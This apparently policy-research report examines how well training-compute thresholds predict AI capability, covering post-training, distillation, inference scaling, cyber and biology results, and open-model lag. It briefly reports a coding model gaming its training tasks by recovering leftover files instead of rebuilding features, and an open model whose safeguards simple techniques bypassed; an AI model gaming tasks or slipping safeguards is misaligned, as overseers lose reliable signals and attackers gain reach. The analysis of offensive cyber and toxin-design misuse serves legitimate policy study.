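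Other developers used much less compute for post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage of training Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million chip-hours. Post-training took about 97,000 more for the reasoning version and 7,000 for the ordinary chat version.

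Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger model in the series, and that the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The money would have bought between 1.5 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the assumptions that Denain and Wu (2026) use for Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*: $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 5–20% utilisation during reinforcement learning. Pre-training took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the shortcut formula, with 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens.

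| Model | Later training as a share of the base model's compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Under 10% | Outside estimate |
| R1-Zero (2025) | About 20% | Outside estimate |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | About 9% | Measured chip-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 2–16% | Converted from cost |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | About 570% | Newsletter |

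Cursor's figures are high partly because it started from a model that someone else had pre-trained. In 2025, Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models. That has happened at Cursor but not at Xiaomi, and the biggest developers rarely publish how their training compute is split.

A raw compute total can also rank a company's less capable model above its more capable one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

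### Distillation

A student model can learn from text the teacher has written or from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information. The text shows only that the next word was "cat", while the probabilities also show that "dog" was nearly as likely and "Tuesday" was much less likely.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model. Its developers fine-tuned it on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which added about 2.5% to its training compute. Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues guess that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train, but their inputs give a range of 4 to 24 times.

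The teacher may belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. There may also be no separate teacher. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor describes finding the point where its model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and inserting a hint there, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to imitate, without the hint, its own behavior with the hint. The compute this takes is counted as ordinary post-training, and there is no larger model whose compute a regulator could add.

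### Synthetic data and training environments

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor impossible. Developers increasingly use models to write these problems, the software in which another model attempts them, and the tests that check its work. Cursor, for example, has an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asks the model in training to rebuild it. The program's existing tests score the result. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

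Generating data can take a lot of computation. The Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate data, compared with 1.5 million hours on Nvidia H100s for all the final training runs. Morrison and colleagues report the two figures separately because an hour on one type of chip isn't equivalent to an hour on the other.

The number of operations used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much model-generated data improves a model. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program discarded the wrong solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the rest. The fine-tuning took about 0.04% of the original training compute. A small model improved enough to beat a model trained with 22 times as much compute, at least when each had 100 tries per problem.

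A badly designed task can use as much compute as a good one but teach the model the wrong behavior. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered traces of a deleted feature from leftover files instead of rebuilding it. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, but a count of operations or tasks would have included them alongside useful practice.

### More computation at run time

Extra run-time computation can go into one long attempt, in which the model corrects its mistakes, or into several separate attempts. The amount is tiny compared with the computation used in training. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, not counting attention. That is a ten-millionth of California's threshold of 10^26.

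The best evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the limit per attempt was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost around $10 on average and at most $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost more than the last.

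AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain as a time horizon, defined as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from it. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. In one simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

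In an earlier AISI comparison of seven models on two simulated attacks, better models improved performance more than larger token budgets did. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the corporate network attack rose almost sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

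Longer runs don't help on every kind of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on difficult mathematics and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the gains varied so much between models that the margins of error were about as large as the average gains. On medical questions, scores rose by 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly added 25 points if it was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points if it wasn't.

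This matters for misuse because an attacker can often see whether an attack worked, while a defender may not find out that an investigation went wrong until much later. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on offensive security tasks but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive one. This single comparison between two benchmarks doesn't prove that run-time compute generally favours attackers.

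High inference costs limit risk only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the hardest new tasks need expensive runs, but the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

### Tools and agent software

Agent software lets a model run programs, search the web, keep notes and divide a job into parts. Davidson and colleagues review the case of Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and more than 20 times the training compute. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute.

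With current models the effect is harder to isolate. In June 2026, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 on a coding index in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's, both at high reasoning settings. In Cursor's software, Composer 2.5 scored 63 and both other models scored lower. The differences are small and may partly reflect different settings, but they are large enough to reverse a ranking without any change to the models.

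### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues tried to compare all these techniques on one scale by estimating a compute-equivalent gain for each, as researchers do for better training methods. Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others made it 100 times more expensive.

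They did no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Where they had no larger model to compare with directly, they assumed that a score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds Δ points is then worth

gain = 10^(Δ/s)

One agent design added 39 points on a question-answering test. With s = 15, a value based on just two models, that gain is equivalent to about a 400-fold increase in training compute. It would be about 90-fold if s were 20 and nearly 8,000-fold if s were 10. The estimate is therefore least reliable where more training compute helps least, which is also where the estimated gains are largest.

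Minerva, a Google model, provides a good test of whether one multiplier can cover different tasks. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then also let it answer each question many times and submit its most common answer. Dividing the combined gains by the gains from fine-tuning alone gives the extra value of voting:

| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | With voting as well | Extra factor from voting |
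|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, and 1,200,000 is too high to take literally. But direct comparisons between models also show that the gain differs between benchmarks. On MATH, the smallest fine-tuned model beat an ordinary model trained with 67 times the compute, so fine-tuning was worth more than a 67-fold increase in compute. On GSM8k, it was worth less than a ninefold increase. An equally weighted average of the logarithms for these two benchmarks gives a gain of about 92-fold, which is far too high for the arithmetic in GSM8k and may be far too low for the competition problems in MATH.

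The techniques also interact. Davidson and colleagues suspect that using several on the same task brings diminishing returns, but they had too little data to check. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, because reinforcement learning had little to build on until the model had enough pre-training. Training can also change how much a model gains from thinking for longer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length can improve accuracy within that limit while reducing the benefit of exceeding it. Most of its experiments used a single training run, so it is unclear how general this finding is.

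The gain is undefined for some tools. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that used GPT-4 and a liquid-handling robot to synthesise chemicals, which no amount of extra pre-training would enable a model to do without the robot. A multiplier can reasonably summarise the effect of one technique on one kind of task at one scale, but the evidence doesn't support using a single multiplier for everything that happens after pre-training.

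### Equal training compute, different budgets

Take two invented models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Model A does well quickly but gains little from more time. Model B starts badly and makes better use of a long run. Their success rates on a set of cyber tasks are:

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 10 million | 35% | 30% |
| 100 million | 40% | 45% |

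If one laboratory tests A with 1 million tokens and another tests B with 10 million, both will report 30%. The models then have the same training compute and reported score, even though A succeeds twice as often as B on short runs and B does better on long ones. The first row is more relevant to someone worried about many cheap attacks, and the last row to someone worried about a well-funded attacker.

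Effective compute doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the same scores. Suppose that with the reference method, tenfold more training compute adds 10 points at any token budget. At 1 million tokens, A is 15 points ahead, so it has about 32 times (10^1.5) as much effective compute as B. At 10 million tokens, A has about three times as much as B, and at 100 million, B has about three times as much as A.

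The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which smaller models that used run-time compute well beat larger ones on hard reasoning problems, though the result depended on the task and the search method.

### Repairing the count

One proposed fix is to weight kinds of compute differently, so that an operation in reinforcement learning counts for more than one in pre-training. The o1 case shows how hard it would be to choose the weight. If reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as pre-training and the result was worth a ninefold increase in pre-training compute, the weight w must satisfy 1 + 0.1w = 9, so w is 80. If training accounts for only a threefold gain and longer thinking for the rest, w is 20. Across the plausible range of gains from training, 1-fold to 100-fold, w ranges from 0 to 990.

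A weight estimated from one model may not suit another. Cursor used at least as much compute on post-training Composer 1.5 as its base model had needed, so a weight of 80 would credit Composer 1.5 with at least 81 times the base model's compute. Nobody has measured a gain close to that. Setting useful weights would require experiments that vary each kind of compute separately, at several scales, and measure the effect on dangerous capabilities as well as on mathematics. Developers would also have an incentive to move work into whichever stage had the lowest weight.

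Itemised reporting would be easier than weighting each use of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and judging the attempts, and recommends publishing the split alongside the total. Xiaomi already publishes this split for cost, with 43.8% spent on attempts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading. A regulator could collect such figures now and decide how to weight them when there is evidence to do so.

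Adding the teacher model's compute to a distilled model's total requires records of which models wrote the training data, how much they wrote, and how much compute they took to train. A company that distils its own model has all of these records. A company that trains on the output of a competitor's product knows what it copied but not how much compute the teacher's training took. The competitor has that figure but may not know about the copying.

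A still broader count would include all the experiments behind a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. In the Olmo 3 project, development took 82% of the chip-hours, excluding data generation. Counting everything would raise the totals several times over. It could also make the measure worse in one respect, because a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work needs fewer experiments and would get a lower figure than they do for an equally capable model.

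The third repair is to score the whole deployed system, including its tools, agent software and token budget. This comes closest to what matters, because people use and misuse whole systems, not just model parameters. It also needs the most data. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance as a curve over run-time compute, along with the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. Their own scores count any correct answer a model submitted, even one it later replaced. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, so a regulator comparing two companies would need both to follow the same testing and scoring rules.

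Even a careful capability score goes out of date, because users can connect a model to new tools after testing. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any test of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. They recommend testing with the best techniques available and applying safeguards before a model reaches a concerning level. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which increasing the token budget from 2 million to 50 million raises a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, enough to cross a capability threshold.

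The developer may also have little control over the system. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that one company may train a model, another run it and a third add the agent software. Ansari also notes that existing compute thresholds place no duties on inference. Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed models, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep compute thresholds for initial screening.

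### Whether the largest developers still lead

Even so, defenders of compute thresholds can argue that a screening rule only has to find the right models to examine. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind collaborators themselves expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest. Large developers can use every technique described here, and they start from stronger base models. If reinforcement learning works better on a strong base, as the small-scale experiments suggest, it may increase the advantage of having more compute.

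Recent cyber results are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Even a crude count will usually identify the companies that make the leading closed models.

The reply is much weaker for abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level, because a lag of six or seven months gives little protection once the first model has them. Models trained with less compute then matter too. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in 2026, used an estimated 7.7 to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and reinforcement learning, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Xiaomi also trained it for an undisclosed length of time between those two stages, and 5 to 9 trillion tokens in that stage would put the total above the threshold. Whether EU law presumes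 that the model poses systemic risk could therefore depend on a training stage about which little is public.

One option is to apply the screening to companies. The joint article suggests regulating organisations to avoid disputes over which compute belongs to which model. Such a rule would cover OpenAI's GPT-5 however little compute it took, but it would not cover someone who downloads an open model and gives it better tools and 50 million tokens.

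## How closely compute tracks dangerous capability

A screening rule based on compute needs a dependable link between a model's training compute and its dangerous capabilities. Public data are good enough to test whether compute predicts general capability. They are patchy on the further link to dangerous capability, mostly because developers publish dangerous-capability results for their best models but don't disclose how much compute they used to train them.

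### General capability

Epoch AI scales its combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. It also estimates training compute for many models. A straight line fitted to 51 model versions with both figures, released between March 2023 and January 2026, rises by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute and accounts for 55% of the variation in scores. The line's typical error is about 11 points, nearly as large as its rise for a tenfold increase in compute.

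Release date predicts the score better than compute does:

| Model versions | Compute alone | Release date alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 55% | 79% | 90% |
| The 38 above 10^24 FLOP | 4% | 73% | 80% |

With both in the fit for all 51, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points and a year's later release about 13.

The second row is more relevant to policy, since the legal thresholds are at 10^25 and 10^26. Its 4% is probably too low, because a narrower range of compute weakens any correlation and the strongest closed models are missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score above 155, but none has a public compute estimate. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) had the same problem with OpenAI's o1. It seems likely that the missing models took a lot of compute, and if so, including them would strengthen the correlation.

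Still, the scatter at equal compute is large. Four models trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP show how large:

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 119.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

Differences in release date explain much of the 27-point spread, but Llama 4 Scout and the updated R1 came out less than two months apart and differ by 12 points. DeepSeek's models improved by 13 points in a year, from V3 to V3.2, while their estimated compute rose by only 27%.

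Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found the same pattern by 2024 in about 100 public models. Families of models differ greatly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but within a family the relation is regular. In three Llama families measured by Ho, Denain and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 11, when the results are converted to the ECI's scale. A developer can therefore predict fairly well what scaling up its own recipe will produce, but a regulator can't predict capability that well from compute when comparing models from different companies and years.

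Frontier scores have also risen faster than growth in compute alone would explain. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, fivefold yearly growth adds about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A general index is useful for judging danger only if abilities rise together, and on ordinary benchmarks they mostly do. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. (The study's method note swaps these figures, but the difference between them is small.) It also found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the individual benchmarks, though the lowest was 0.46. All these correlations are higher than they would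 be among current models alone, because they include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task.

### Autonomous work

Of the three kinds of dangerous capability, autonomous work follows the general index most closely. METR measures it with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line from their capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data.

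That leaves at most 15% for everything else, including compute, and some of that must be measurement error. So once a regulator knows a model's general capability, knowing its training compute as well can only slightly improve a forecast of its time horizon.

Compute is more useful before a model has been tested. Together, the fitted line and the Llama slopes imply that a developer who repeats the same recipe with ten times the compute gets a time horizon about four times as long (2.8 to 5.5 times across the three families). This prediction fails when the recipes differ. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out less than six months apart in 2025, and the line implies that GPT-5's time horizon is eight times as long as GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth of the compute.

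### Cyber capability

AISI supplements its simulated network attacks with short tasks that each need a particular skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) includes DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold.

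On 70 short tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Either way, V4-Pro's rank depends on which kind of attack a regulator is worried about, and a single operation count can't reflect that difference.

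The largest recent jump came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, some reported only in developers' system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards). It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The jump was clearest in exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence is weaker for finding weaknesses, because companies with access to the model recorded far more vulnerabilities but also spent far more money looking.

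An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave partners in April was much stronger. Both versions would presumably be on the same side of any legal threshold.

General capability explains less of the variation in cyber performance than in autonomous work. The cyber benchmark CyScenarioBench counts only fully completed multi-step operations. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark completed none, although its general capability score of 155 on the ECI is only one point below that of Claude Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a model gets no credit for finishing nine-tenths of an operation. In principle, compute could help explain what the ECI misses, but nobody outside the companies can check because neither Anthropic nor Meta has published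 the compute for these models.

### Biology and specialised models

Biology provides the clearest cases of capability that a general compute threshold misses. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The shortcut formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. Researchers later used fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Including them would have made the model more dangerous with almost no extra compute.

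Much smaller models can be a concern too. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed the scoring of a drug-design model so that it favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and synthesis is a serious obstacle. But reversing the scoring made the model dangerous without any increase in scale.

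Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the 10^23-operation threshold that the revoked US executive order set for biological-sequence models. The drug-design model fell far below that threshold, which wouldn't have covered it anyway because it wasn't a sequence model. A general capability index doesn't help either, because highly specialised models may score low while being very capable in their own field, as Epoch AI warns. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and would leave them partly to other rules, but this is adequate only where such rules exist.

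### Counting hits and misses

A compute threshold sorts models into two groups, so its errors can be counted like those of a medical screening test. A false negative is a capable model below the threshold, and a false positive is a model above it that turns out less capable than feared. Too few models have both a compute estimate and comparable dangerous-capability results, so the count here uses general capability as a proxy. The cutoff for a capable model is an ECI score of 140, which falls between OpenAI's o1-preview (136) and o1 (143).

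Of the 51 model versions, 23 came out between January 2025 and January 2026. Fourteen of these score above 140 and nine below.

| Threshold | Capable models caught (of 14) | Less capable models flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 | 7 |

The EU's threshold covers four of the fourteen capable models. Lowering it enough to cover all fourteen would leave out only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the capability cutoff from 140 to 145 gives a similar result, with the EU's threshold covering two of six capable models.

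These examples show the four possible outcomes at 10^25:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | Hit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 | Hit |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.7 | False positive |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139.2 | False positive |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 | False negative |
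| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 | False negative |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 131.1 | Correctly left out |

The counts understate the share of high-scoring models that the threshold catches. They leave out at least 20 closed models from 2025 in the data that score above 140 but have no compute estimate, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. If all 20 exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would catch 24 of 34 models, or 71%, instead of 29%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the 20 include small models such as GPT-5 nano.

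The compute estimates are also uncertain. GPT-4.5 would stay above the 10^25 threshold even if its estimate were 30 times too high. The ten false negatives have estimates between 3.0 and 5.8 × 10^24, so several would cross the threshold if their true compute were two or three times higher. Errors of that size are plausible. Epoch AI's published figures for Grok 3 have ranged from 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI also leaves out the compute used for synthetic data, which the European Commission counts. A few of the false negatives may therefore legally be above the threshold.

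The false positives were also partly justified. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but a large base model is the best starting point for it. A regulator who exempted GPT-4.5 because of its modest scores would have been relying on OpenAI not to add that training, which takes much less compute than pretraining. Since a false alarm does little harm, ten misses are a much bigger problem for a screening rule than two false alarms.

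### How long a frontier result stays at the frontier

The misses accumulate because later models reach the same level with less compute. Three pairs from the ECI data show how quickly this can happen:

| Larger model | Later model with a similar or higher ECI | Delay | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.0 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.4 | 18 months | 2.7-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), 142.2 | 3 months | 8-fold |
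| Grok 4 (July 2025), 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 6–7 months | 86-fold |

The last figure reflects xAI's heavy use of compute as much as the efficiency of Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. In one case there was no delay. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 with an ECI of 139.9, and GPT-4.5, which used about 100 times the compute, followed a month later with 137.7. The margins of error overlap, so the two scores are best treated as equal.

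Public estimates of the lag more often compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of compute. That comparison matters for safety because an open model's developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found three months. So the gap in general capability has widened slightly. It may also be larger than measured, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

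The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models may have narrowed. AISI puts it at four to seven months for the open models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from simulated networks, which are closer to real attacks but fewer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that one of those models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI found a similar lag for its successor, GLM-5.3.

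An open model can gain a particular dangerous ability before it matches the frontier overall. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside tests support their main finding. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of Firefox. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

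A lag of half a year gives defenders some time to fix software with the help of the best closed models, but it gives legislators almost no time to revise a threshold, which may take them years.

### The price of running a model

The cost of using a given ability is also falling, a trend separate from the fall in training compute. Training compute determines who can make a capable model, while the price of running one affects how many people can use it and how often.

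Training compute and the compute needed to run a model can move in opposite directions. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's Gemma 2 9B has about a twentieth as many parameters, so it needs about a twentieth of the compute to produce each token. Yet it took slightly more compute to train, 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because Google trained it on far more text. A developer can use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. The price of using a model also depends on chips, profit margins and competition, none of which affect the amount of compute used in training.

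Estimates of how fast prices fall vary even more than estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found the price per token at fixed performance falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study found that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

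AISI's cost figures are more direct evidence about dangerous abilities. At developers' list prices, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress in the attack, so this comparison overstates its price advantage. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 in compute.

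Some capable models can run on equipment people already have at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. A fall in price can thus greatly increase the number of people able to misuse a capability without changing any model's training compute.

### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

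Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to base policy on. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case that better data, post-training and new designs can all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. Risk also depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as where people use a model and what its developer did to make it safe. According to the primer, thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the quantity measured has a clear, well-evidenced relation to harm. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated.

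Some of the primer's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. The primer notes that Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B and that Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. Those comparisons are based on parameter count, and a model with far fewer parameters can take more compute to train, as Gemma 2 9B did compared with BLOOM. The primer also cites an image-recognition task that needed 16,000 processor cores in 2012 and only two cores and four graphics chips a year later. Graphics chips do many more operations per second than processor cores, so using fewer chips doesn't show that the task took fewer operations. The primer also expected no existing model to meet the thresholds, although GPT-4 was already above 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate.

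Better evidence since then shows that Hooker was right that the relation between compute and capability is unstable. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores nine points above GPT-4.5 with about a ninetieth of the compute, and even a tenfold error in one of the estimates would leave a ninefold difference. Among models above 10^24 FLOP with public estimates, compute predicts very little about their scores.

Heim and Koessler replied to a critic in 2024 that she had misunderstood the purpose of compute thresholds, since they wanted to use compute only as a first filter. The continued lead of a few rich companies supports their argument. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from two of the developers that any sensible threshold would cover, and open models reached similar abilities months later.

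Two of their supporting claims have held up less well. They expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, but the arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the yearly rise in the best ECI score. They also advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, but some developers now use more compute for post-training than for pre-training.

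The disagreement is now mostly about which models a regulator wants to find. A compute filter can still find the first model with a new dangerous ability, but not later ones, which may be smaller and available to download. Heim and Koessler suggested pairing compute with capability tests or numbers of users, and Cohere's primer suggested thresholds that change over time. Either would help with the later models, provided that somebody tests them.

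### When the tests are wrong

Capability tests, the usual alternative to compute, have their own errors. One is saturation, where the best models all score near the maximum. Some observers concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, partly because they compared the two on nearly saturated tests. New, harder benchmarks then showed a large gap. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes the same problem with established cyber benchmarks, which can confirm that a model has reached a certain level but can't measure how far it exceeds that level.

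Even the maximum score can be unclear. ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 real software vulnerabilities, estimates that only 60% to 70% of them allow the full attack that the test demands. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that scores 60% is much closer to the maximum than the raw percentage suggests.

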